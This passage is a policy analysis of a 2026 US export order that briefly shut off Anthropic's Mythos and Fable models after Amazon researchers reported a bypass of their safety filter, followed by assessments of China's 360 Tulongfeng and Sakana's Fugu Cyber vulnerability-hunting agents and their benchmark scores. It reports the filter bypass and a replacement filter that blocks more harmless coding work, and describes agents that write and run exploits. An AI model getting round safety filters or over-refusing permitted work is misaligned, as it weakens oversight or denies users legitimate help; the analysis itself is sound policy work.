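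If these results are right, a licence requirement could not have kept that ability from China, because a Chinese company already had it. But the results come from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Someone who kept trying might use the same bypass to find harder flaws. Anthropic replies that the bypass let through only borderline requests, which its filter had blocked as a safety margin. The filter deliberately refuses many harmless requests so that a small failure does not let dangerous ones through. Anthropic says researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Nobody has published Amazon's report or the government's analysis of it, so outsiders can't check whether Sacks or Anthropic described the bypass fairly.

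A second dispute concerned SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which had joined Project Glasswing in the expansion of 2 June. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relied on Wired's reporting. SK Telecom itself does little business in China, with seven employees there and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. Officials were more worried about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. SK Telecom denied any ties to China.

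The SK Telecom dispute was probably more background to the order than its cause, since officials had not threatened export controls when they asked for the company's removal. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, The Washington Post wrote that Amazon's report came on top of the Korean dispute and that the administration lost confidence in Anthropic's management. Other anonymous sources said officials feared that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass, a claim that The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* treats as unconfirmed.

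Lutnick gave yet another reason, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The worry is reasonable, given what Mythos-class models can do, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports it. But Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses he had in mind, and he had to assert such a risk to use section 744.22. His wording is therefore weak evidence of what officials had learned.

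Some observers suspected that the order reflected a government grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. His remark does not show why the Commerce Department acted, but the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which made the suspicion harder to dismiss.

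Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the decision as they would a licence application, but said that "is informed" letters do not require this. Asked about the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's views accurately, CAISI was responsible for assessing the risk and also thought highly of the safeguards. The order is consistent with that view if officials would not tolerate any known bypass of such a capable model, but Anthropic had said openly at launch that some bypasses were likely.

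### The terms of the return

As a technical remedy, Anthropic built a new filter in consultation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work than the old filter did.

In his withdrawal letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

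Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to notify officials promptly of significant bypasses and to share its reports on malicious activity with them before publication. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

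Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. The draft rates bypasses by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much skill they require and how easily others could discover them. The first criterion resembles the foreign availability test, since a bypass scores low if weaker models on the market can already do the same thing. Amazon's finding would score low on this criterion, at least based on Anthropic's results. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic proposed it after the event and had an obvious interest in the answer.

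Nobody published a general standard for when the government would intervene or end an intervention. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if they expect disclosure to lead to a recall. Outside researchers have this incentive too, because Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon itself had invested. The commitment to notify officials of bypasses encourages disclosure, but it binds only Anthropic.

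### Security executives and allied governments

On 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. By 16 June it had more than 125 signatories, including Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and Katie Moussouris, who pioneered programmes that pay researchers to report flaws. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising software flaws but "are not uniquely good".

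Published tests partly support them, since GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview on *ExploitGym*. But GPT-5.5 is American too, and Commerce could have written to OpenAI as easily as to Anthropic. The comparison is a good argument against singling out one company, but much weaker evidence that a control on all the leading US models would fail. For such a control to fail, foreign models would have to match the US ones. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested them.

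Allied governments instead objected that the order treated their citizens like those of China. The order became one of the main topics of the AI talks when G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", according to Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, who accused Washington of starting to use American AI as a weapon against its allies (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) described a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of trusted partners from the ban. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reported that these partners could be countries or companies, and that much of the discussion took place with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner.

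The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress within weeks. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could switch it off at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was milder, saying that both sides would gain from European use of the best models and praising US efforts to make AI companies act responsibly.

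The first exemption, issued nine days after the summit, used the phrase "trusted partners" but covered only American institutions and their staff. A French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French bank could not. European officials' complaints about depending on Washington's decisions were largely familiar, but the officials now had a concrete example.

Before the order, the foreign organisations with access to Mythos included SK hynix and Samsung, two of the world's largest memory chip makers. Both had joined Project Glasswing in the same expansion as SK Telecom. Britain's AISI had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order covered all of them because it made no exception for allied companies or governments. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to its wider group of American and international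 partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but it did not name any foreign partners. Anthropic was therefore still consulting Washington about which foreign partners should get the model after the licence requirement had ended.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The harm was probably modest, because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic shut it off, too little time for most partners to build it into their work. The directive also did not cover Mythos Preview. The abruptness of the shutoff worried foreign customers more than the loss of the tool.

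### What the order tested

The order showed that the government could get a hosted model withdrawn quickly under favourable conditions. Anthropic ran the service itself and complied at once, despite disagreeing with the order. The government would have had more difficulty with a developer that sued first or had already placed copies of its model in data centres abroad.

Nobody can tell from public evidence whether the order kept anything from Chinese or Russian intelligence. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days before the shutdown, and Commerce has not disclosed any attempt by a foreign service to use it. Measuring the order's effect would require knowing what those services wanted to do with the model and how well their next best tool did the same job, and the order produced no information about either.

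Eighteen days is also too short to show how foreign buyers and developers would respond to a lasting control. BIS ordinarily has four months to assess foreign availability, and large organisations often take longer than that to change a major supplier. Foreign companies did see a sales opportunity. The Chinese security company 360 announced its Tulongfeng system while the order was in force, and Sakana AI in Japan has marketed its Fugu Cyber as free of export risk. But neither company could have built a competitive system in 18 days, so their announcements do not show what a long ban would cause. Macron's prediction about buyers remains untested for the same reason.

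The licensing system went largely untested. Lutnick eased the order by exempting a list of institutions and then ended it through negotiation, so other developers learned little about how BIS would judge an application to serve, for example, a German power company. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the previous state of affairs under a fragile truce. That is about right for ordinary Fable 5 users, but it understates the change for Anthropic, which now knows that the government can turn off its main product in an evening.

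### US policy after June

Commerce appears to have issued no general rule on foreign access to AI models by early December 2026. The main framework is still an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It lets developers voluntarily show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. When a congressman asked at the July hearing what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that developers now knew the bureau could restrict a model's spread, according to S&P Global. Developers can therefore decline to take part, but they risk receiving a similar letter.

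Mayer Brown had suggested a more predictable approach, in which BIS would identify the technical characteristics that make a model dangerous and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. All developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence, and anyone could check whether foreign models met the same thresholds.

The department instead went back to regulating chips. Its rule of 19 November 2026 targets Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but rent them in third countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau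 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing limits on chip shipments.

This rule may slow the training of Chinese models, but it does not require a licence when a foreigner uses an American model. It also formally deleted 4E091, the Biden administration's unenforced control-list entry for model weights.

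## 360's Tulongfeng in China

On 24 June 2026, while the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology announced what it called China's version of Mythos. Zhou Hongyi founded the company, which many people still call Qihoo 360, in 2005. It grew through antivirus software and later took on security work for companies and the government. The South China Morning Post calls it the "largest cybersecurity firm in China". Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that the company is under US sanctions because it is suspected of supplying technology to the Chinese military.

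Zhou presented two systems at a security conference in Beijing. Tulongfeng looks for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen automates defence. The names allude to two legendary weapons in a Chinese martial arts novel.

360 already had a strong record of finding software flaws by hand. Its Vulcan team won attention at the Pwn2Own hacking contest from 2015 to 2017 with attacks on Internet Explorer, Chrome and Adobe Flash. By 2020 it was by far the largest Chinese contributor to Microsoft's bug bounty programme, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. One member, Yuki Chen, made nearly 70% of the team's submissions. Rival Chinese teams later overtook 360. The company therefore has an obvious reason to want software that can do some of its best researchers' work. Its record of finding flaws by hand also makes it hard to tell how much the software contributed when 360 reports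 a flaw.

### How 360 describes the two systems

Tulongfeng is a system of several specialised agents that divide up the work of an expert team. CBINews' *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the steps. The agents first build a threat model, which describes who might attack the target and where, and choose the riskiest parts to examine. They then follow data through the program from file to file. In the earlier example of the overlong name, an agent would start at the box where the user types the name and trace the name to the line that copies it into 64 bytes of memory without checking its length.

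To confirm the suspected flaw, the agents set up a sandbox (an isolated copy of the target), write exploit code and run it there. 360 says this step is why Tulongfeng reports confirmed flaws rather than suspected ones. Afterwards the agents review the job and keep the lessons for later ones. The company also supplies them with knowledge from 20 years of security work, including a vulnerability database and a large collection of malware.

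Yitianzhen defends live networks by planning its own tasks, judging which alerts are serious and coordinating the response, according to Securities Times' *三六零发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋 周鸿祎称漏洞发现能力正成为新的战略能力*. Zhou's reason for building it was that even a good search cannot find every flaw. Securities Times describes a launch, but Wang wrote in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* that 360 still planned to release it. The announcement included no performance figures, so it is unclear how well Yitianzhen works.

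None of these accounts names the language models inside either system. This matters because the base model largely determines how much an agent system depends on foreign technology and how much it could improve with a new one.

### Why Zhou chose agents

Zhou conceded that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in base capability, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not say which test the figure came from, and it is probably best read as a rough impression. US limits on chip exports are part of the reason for the gap. Zhou described the American approach as relying on the strongest model, computing power and chips.

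Zhou argued that China could not risk waiting for its models to catch up. American organisations could already use Mythos to scan software that Chinese companies run, while Chinese companies had no access to it, an imbalance he called "one-way transparency". Combining a weaker model with expert knowledge and tools would let 360 start at once, and he said this approach gave Tulongfeng capabilities equivalent to Mythos's. He compared the American route to raising a genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team.

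Zhou went further and called Mythos a cyber nuclear weapon that China had to match to deter its use. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports his phrase as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". The analogy is poor in at least one respect, because a country can show that it has a missile and still have the missile, but it cannot demonstrate an unknown flaw without helping its rival to patch it. Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body and sells the product he was recommending, so he had more than one reason to stress the danger.

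His practical argument matters more than his rhetoric. He assumes that a good agent system can make up for a weaker model, and other Chinese security teams have published results relevant to this assumption.

### What agents add to a Chinese model

Tencent (2026) ran its Xuanwu Atuin system on CyberGym, the test in which a model reproduces known flaws from descriptions. Atuin used GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and solved 84.0% of the tasks. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Each company ran its own test, so some of the 15-point difference may reflect different time limits or other settings. But the difference is large, even though the model was running in an agent program both times.

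The Chinese security vendor NSFOCUS has published much more detail than 360 about how its system works. Ordinary programs start each task, track the time and check the submission, while the model reads code, forms hypotheses and builds the test input. Before submitting anything, the system checks that the crash occurred in the right file, was of the right type, triggered the expected error detector and came from the flaw described, and that the input format was valid. If any check fails, the system sends the model back to look for the right flaw instead of an easier crash. These checks build a human expert's suspicion of easy crashes into the software.

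NSFOCUS allowed up to four and a half hours per task and solved 93.63% of tasks with GLM-5.2 and 95.02% with the newer GLM-5.3. The gain was probably small because roughly 5% of the tasks have vague descriptions, which left little room for a higher score. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model hardly matters once the surrounding system is good enough.

| System | Base model | CyberGym score |
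|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Xuanwu Atuin | GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Fudan University's Whitzard | not given | 91.2% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.2 | 93.63% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.3 | 95.02% |
| Claude Mythos 5, for comparison | itself | 83.8% |

CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) reports the Whitzard score, which dates from August. All the Chinese systems in the table scored higher than Mythos 5, but they used software built for this kind of task.

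American models also gain from such software. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* describes an agent system that used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model and scored 97%, more than 12 points above Mythos 5. Yet on the harder *ExploitGym*, in a plainer set-up, Opus 4.6 produced only about a tenth as many working exploits as Mythos Preview. This supports Zhou's claim that agents can lift a weaker model, but it also makes a high CyberGym score weak evidence of equality with Mythos.

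The result also weakens Zhou's contrast between an American route and a Chinese one. Some US companies put the same kind of software around a stronger model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran Mythos Preview inside its own agent software and found it clearly better at combining several flaws into a working attack. If both countries build good agent systems, the difference between their models may reappear on harder tasks.

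Zhou said that only 360 had deployed the agent approach successfully. This was doubtful even at the time, because Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) had reported in April new flaws found with AI. The Chinese state had also encouraged this work for years by backing the Robot Hacking Games, a series of contests for software that finds, exploits and patches flaws automatically (Cary, *Robot Hacking Games*, 2021).

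Other large Chinese vendors have published less. QiAnXin and Sangfor have both sold language-model assistants for security teams since 2023, mainly to sort alerts and help investigate incidents, but there seem to be no public scores to compare with Mythos's. In June, Xidian University released XuanZhi, a model for cryptographic research and configuring defences, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Xidian did not release test results either. Alert-sorting assistants do a different job from Mythos, so a government would have little reason to count them as substitutes.

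### 360's count of flaws

360 has not published a CyberGym result for Tulongfeng that would place it in the table. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* noted at the launch that there were no independent tests of the system. The company instead cites the number of flaws it has found.

In April, 360 reported nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities found with an earlier version of the system. More than 50 were high-severity flaws that national vulnerability databases or the products' makers had confirmed (Gu, 2026, *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露*). By late June the total was 3,432, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, about 3%. Reuters could not verify either June figure.

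The 3 per cent of flaws that the authorities have confirmed is a lower limit on the share that are real. About 2,400 of the flaws were less than ten weeks old, and officials may not have reviewed them yet. The figure also seems to leave out confirmations by software makers. In a study that 360 published the day before the launch, its agents found 13 new flaws in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. The project confirmed 12 and had fixed 5, according to Caijing's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), which ran the company's own text. If that confirmation rate held everywhere, 360 would have found more than 3,000 genuine flaws. But 360 chose which case to describe, and flaws are probably easier to find in a young AI tool than in Windows.

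The low count is somewhat surprising given Tulongfeng's design. If Tulongfeng really writes and runs an exploit for every flaw before reporting it, each report should include proof and be quick to check. Either the authorities are very slow, 360 had not yet sent them most of the flaws, or many of the 3,432 flaws lack a working exploit. 360 could resolve this by publishing how many flaws it had submitted and how many the authorities had rejected.

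The severity of the flaws is also unclear. CBINews describes all 105 confirmed flaws as high-risk, while Securities Times says only that several received that rating. Raw counts are weak evidence for any company's claims. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported that critics of Anthropic pointed out in April that only a few dozen entries in the public CVE list, the standard register of known flaws, credited the company. But Anthropic had outside support from Mozilla, which said that Mythos had helped it find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser.

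Two of 360's individual claims are easier to check. The first concerns CVE-2026-32190, a flaw in Microsoft Office that lets an attacker run code when someone opens a malicious document. 360 says the flaw had gone unnoticed for about eight years and that its agent found it within minutes. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32845 · Microsoft · 365 Apps For Enterprise+1* (2026) lists Guang Gong and two others as the finders. Gong is known for earlier research at 360, so the credit fits the company's claim to the discovery. The credit doesn't show whether the agent found the flaw in minutes or Gong's team told it where to look.

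The second is CVE-2026-24293, a flaw in the Windows kernel that could give an attacker full control of a machine. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it. 360 may have found it independently and reported it later, as often happens in this field. But in June Zhou still listed a five-year-old Windows kernel flaw among Tulongfeng's successes, along with the Office flaw and a ten-year-old one in Excel, and said Microsoft had recognised all three. Microsoft's public credit for the kernel flaw does not support that claim.

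360's performance at the Tianfu Cup, a large Chinese hacking contest, is probably the best evidence that the system is useful. The company came first this year and said the agents had contributed about half of the flaws it found there. The third-placed team made similar claims for its own AI, according to *Do the Chinese now have their own Claude Mythos?*. Contest judges check that an attack works but do not normally check who or what came up with it.

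### The comparison with Big Sleep

Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, analysed 360's announcements for the research group Natto Thoughts a few weeks after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. He thought the company's abilities were significant but did not yet match the reasoning Anthropic had described. He suggested Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, as a closer comparison. Big Sleep speeds up separate stages of an expert's work, while Mythos can go from reading code to a finished exploit largely on its own.

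This would still be a useful tool, since Big Sleep has found flaws that years of automated testing had missed. The difference from Mythos matters most for groups without experts. A team like Vulcan could do the steps that a Big Sleep-like system leaves out. A small criminal group could not, but Mythos would do more of those steps for it.

Benincasa was judging the April claims, and 360 has since described a system that writes and tests exploits without help. If that description is accurate, Tulongfeng is now closer to Mythos than he thought. Some of Zhou's other remarks give reason to doubt this. He told journalists that agents left to reason freely can get stuck in loops, use up tens of millions of tokens and do unpredictable things inside a company's network, and that business customers would prefer agents with fixed workflows and permissions. He was talking about office work, but a company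 with that view might build its security agents the same way. Such agents would be reliable on the kinds of flaw their designers foresaw but less helpful on unfamiliar ones.

An independent laboratory could settle much of this by giving Tulongfeng and Mythos Preview the same programs, the same time and a similar budget, with no human help. The programs should contain flaws that became known only after both systems were trained, so that neither system's training data could include the answers. The laboratory would count false alarms as well as real finds, and would require exploits that work with the usual memory defences switched on. It could then test both systems on a cyber range such as AISI's "The Last Ones". Running Tulongfeng's agents with a different base model would show how much of the result came from the agents.

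Nobody seems likely to run this test soon. US and British testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without permission, but testing Tulongfeng would require 360 to let a foreign government study what its founder calls a strategic weapon. 360 could offer a weaker check on its own by publishing a digital fingerprint of each report on the day its agents produce it, then revealing the report after the product's maker has fixed the flaw. Outsiders could then at least confirm the dates and quality of the findings, which would make disputes like the one over the Windows flaw easier to resolve.

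### China's rule on reporting flaws

Benincasa thinks all this may matter less than what happens to a flaw after 360 finds it. Under a regulation in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Outside researchers may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but they generally may not publish details before a fix exists or give unpublished details to anyone else abroad.

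Accounts differ on whether outside researchers must also inform the state. According to SecurityWeek's summary of Benincasa's analysis, both companies and researchers must do so before they disclose a flaw publicly. The regulation only encourages researchers to report, and Natto Thoughts has used the more careful phrase "incentivize or mandate". In practice the pressure to report is strong. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because one of the company's engineers had not promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software. The engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintained the software.

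360 follows the expected route. It said it had reported both the Office and the Windows flaw to the national vulnerability database. The CNNVD, one of the databases that confirmed its April findings, belongs to a body under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. 360 has therefore given the Chinese state the details of the 105 confirmed flaws it cites as proof of quality.

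Suppose Mythos finds ten times as many serious flaws as Tulongfeng. If Mythos's users report those flaws directly to the software makers, most become useless to attackers once people install the patches. An intelligence service that sees Tulongfeng's smaller number weeks before a patch exists can use them in the meantime, and it needs only a few good ones. Benincasa told Bloomberg, whose report Insurance Journal carried, that improvements in discovery can "translate more directly into offensive use" in China because companies and the state work so closely together.

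A duty to report does not, however, prove that the intelligence services exploit what they receive, and outsiders rarely know whether the state or the product's maker heard about a given flaw first. Western governments also keep some flaws secret for their own use, and several US agencies were among the institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. But American researchers have no general duty to tell their government what they find, so US agencies have to find or buy flaws that Chinese agencies can get for free.

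Export controls on Mythos may deny Chinese companies a better tool for finding flaws, but they have no effect on the flaws these companies find with their own tools and then report. The US government would have to care about the speed of patching at least as much as about who has the best model.

### Who can use Tulongfeng

360 did not put Tulongfeng on general sale. In April it was using the earlier system only in its own searches for major flaws. At the June launch Zhou announced an alliance, which ChinaTechNews translates as "Rock Shield", and said 360 would open both systems first to important Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure. The first members include the operating-system makers UnionTech and Kylin; the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Biren; the business software company Kingdee; and China Mobile's cloud business. Wang counts 20 domestic suppliers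 in all.

The resemblance to Project Glasswing is deliberate, and Zhou drew the comparison himself. But Glasswing included foreign organisations, while all the named members of 360's alliance are Chinese. *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos* (Ofonagoro, 2026) found it unclear whether the tool is available overseas. *第一时间解读* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026), an assessment for the research company Gartner, describes the tool as open only to an elite group of domestic partners. It warns that technology chiefs in China face a double exclusion, presumably because most of them can use neither Mythos nor Tulongfeng. It advises their companies to patch faster and to isolate their Chinese computer systems from their other systems.

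A foreign company might not want Tulongfeng even if 360 offered it. A German manufacturer that let the system scan its products would have to assume that the Chinese authorities might learn of any flaw before a patch was ready. US sanctions on 360 would also deter many buyers. A Japanese or Gulf company that lost access to Mythos in June could not have replaced it with Tulongfeng.

The foreign availability test applies differently to China, because China produces the system. An American company that wanted to sell a controlled model to China could cite Tulongfeng without showing that anyone else can buy it. The company would still have to show that Tulongfeng is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity. Zhou's speech and a count of mostly unconfirmed flaws would be weak evidence of either, and BIS would probably want an independent evaluation, which Tulongfeng has never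 had.

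## Sakana AI's Fugu Cyber in Japan

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, sells to foreign customers and has used the US order of June 2026 in its marketing. Its Fugu systems are orchestrators, which hand work to other models. Sakana launched the first two, Fugu and Fugu Ultra, in June and promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" in its announcement, *Sakana Fugu*. That promise is doubtful because the models Sakana named that month as doing the work were all American. A security version, Fugu Cyber, followed on 21 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Sakana AI Launches Fugu-Cyber with High Benchmark Scores Amid Scrutiny* (2026).

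### How the orchestrator divides a task

A customer sends Fugu one request and gets one answer, as with an ordinary model. Two earlier papers by Sakana researchers explain most of how Fugu produces that answer.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, trained a coordinator with only 0.6 billion parameters that delegates all the work of answering a question to seven larger models. At each turn, it reads the conversation so far, picks one of the models and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans the work or criticises a partial solution. A worker produces a piece of the solution, such as code or a calculation. A verifier judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after a maximum number of turns, normally five. To train the coordinator, the researchers repeatedly tested slightly altered copies of it on real tasks and blended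 the most successful copies into the next version. The roles seem to help, since the average score on four tests fell from 70.4 to 67.0 when the researchers removed them.

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, training a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write the whole plan. For each of up to five steps, it writes an instruction in plain English, picks a model to carry it out and lists the earlier answers that model may read. For one programming problem, it assigned one model to devise an algorithm and a second, which could read the first one's answer, to implement it in Python. In training, a plan scored 0 if software could not parse it, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. The Conductor learned by trial and error to add planning and checking steps for hard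 problems and omit them for easy ones.

Training used only two Nvidia H100 chips, but it also needed many calls to the larger models. Limits on chip exports would therefore hardly stop anyone from building an orchestrator of this size, while losing access to the larger models would be a much bigger obstacle.

The products differ somewhat from the research. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the basic Fugu drops the three roles to save time and picks one model for each input. Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor. It hides each model's work from the others unless the plan specifies sharing it, because later models tended to follow the first one's approach. Sakana has not said which design Fugu Cyber uses.

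### One security task, step by step

The technical report describes how Fugu Ultra handled a code-breaking problem from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Fugu Ultra had to write a program that recovers part of the secret key of a cipher similar to FEAL, an encryption method from the 1980s.

In the standard attack, the attacker chooses pairs of messages with a particular difference, has the cipher encrypt them, and works out how that difference should change during encryption. The attacker can then test guesses at part of the key, because a correct guess reproduces the predicted difference and most wrong guesses do not. If the program contains the wrong predicted difference, it will run without errors but reject the right key.

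Fugu Ultra first gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote an attack and accepted it as correct. Fugu Ultra then told GPT-5.5 to act as a mathematics specialist, rederive the whole attack from first principles, and trace the cipher bit by bit to find the value of the difference. In TRINITY's terms, Opus was a worker, while GPT-5.5 was partly a worker and partly a verifier. Fugu Ultra could combine the two roles because it writes its own instructions.

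The orchestrator contributed a useful step that a human user might not have thought of, which was to get a second opinion on the mathematics from a model that is good at mathematics. But an Anthropic model wrote the attack and an OpenAI model checked the theory. Researchers also broke the cipher decades ago, so the example provides little evidence about attacks on modern software.

### The CyberGym score

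Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a score of 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Sakana calls its result comparable to theirs, which is fair judging by the scores alone. The lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber is about 20 of the test's 1,507 tasks and could be due to chance.

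The bigger uncertainty is how Sakana ran the test. AgentPedia, a website about AI agents, reports that Sakana has not disclosed Fugu Cyber's worker models, the number of agents, how they are connected, their prompts, the number of retries or the computing budget. ThreatCluster also says the benchmark method is undisclosed.

Retries matter especially for an orchestrator. Suppose three models can each solve 80% of the tasks, but not the same 80%. A system that tries all three and can recognise a correct answer will solve every task that any one of them can. Recognising an answer is fairly easy on CyberGym because a correct answer crashes the program, although the system still has to tell the right crash from an unrelated one. Fugu Cyber's score may therefore come as much from more attempts as from better reasoning. A fair comparison would give GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview the same budget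 for repeated attempts.

Sakana appears not to have published a result for Fugu Cyber on the harder tests, *ExploitGym* and the cyber ranges.

### What 72.1% on CTI-REALM means

Fugu Cyber's second score, 72.1%, comes from *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a test of defensive work by researchers at Microsoft. It measures whether an AI agent can read a report about an attack and write a rule that detects the attack in a company's logs. The researchers carried out attacks on Linux machines and on Microsoft's Azure cloud and recorded the logs, which also contain harmless activity. The agent has to find the relevant reports, explore the logs, try out queries and submit a rule.

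In an easy task, the agent must detect someone feeding commands to a Linux scheduling tool, a common way for intruders to keep their access. In a hard one, it must recognise when an administrator creates a specially restricted group in a cloud directory and then adds accounts to it.

The final score is a weighted sum of five marks:

| What the agent must do | Weight | How the test marks it |
|---|---|---|
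| Find the relevant threat reports | 12.5% | A language model judges |
| Identify the attack techniques | 7.5% | Overlap with the correct list |
| Find the right logs | 10% | Overlap with the correct list |
| Run at least two successful queries | 5% | Yes or no |
| Write a good detection rule | 65% | Accuracy on the logs, plus a language model's judgement |

Sakana calls its 72.1% a "success rate", but it does not mean that 72.1% of Fugu Cyber's rules worked. If P is the average mark for the first four items and D is the mark for the rule itself, then

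score = 0.35 × P + 0.65 × D.

An agent with perfect marks for the first four items would need a D of only 0.57 to score 72.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the Microsoft paper, had a P of about 0.76. If Fugu Cyber did equally well on those items, its D would be about 0.70. A rule that catches only some of the attack's traces, or raises some false alarms, gets partial credit, so D is not a pass rate either.

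Opus 4.6 scored 63.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.2% to 71.2%. Fugu Cyber's score is just above that range, so it is probably a real improvement if the test conditions were similar, but they may not have been. Chakraborty and colleagues gave every model the same simple agent program and at most 70 messages per task, and Sakana has not said whether it did the same. Sakana also does not say whether it used the 25-task or the 50-task version of the test. Some of the gain may come from newer worker models, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out after the paper.

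For export controls, CTI-REALM matters less than CyberGym, because it tests only defensive work.

### Who can buy it

Applicants for access to Fugu Cyber must describe their intended use and give verified contact information, and Sakana AI's staff review each request by hand. The usage policy prohibits offensive misuse. Customers pay by the token and must ask the sales team for the price. The monthly subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200, cover the other Fugu models but not Fugu Cyber, according to Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*.

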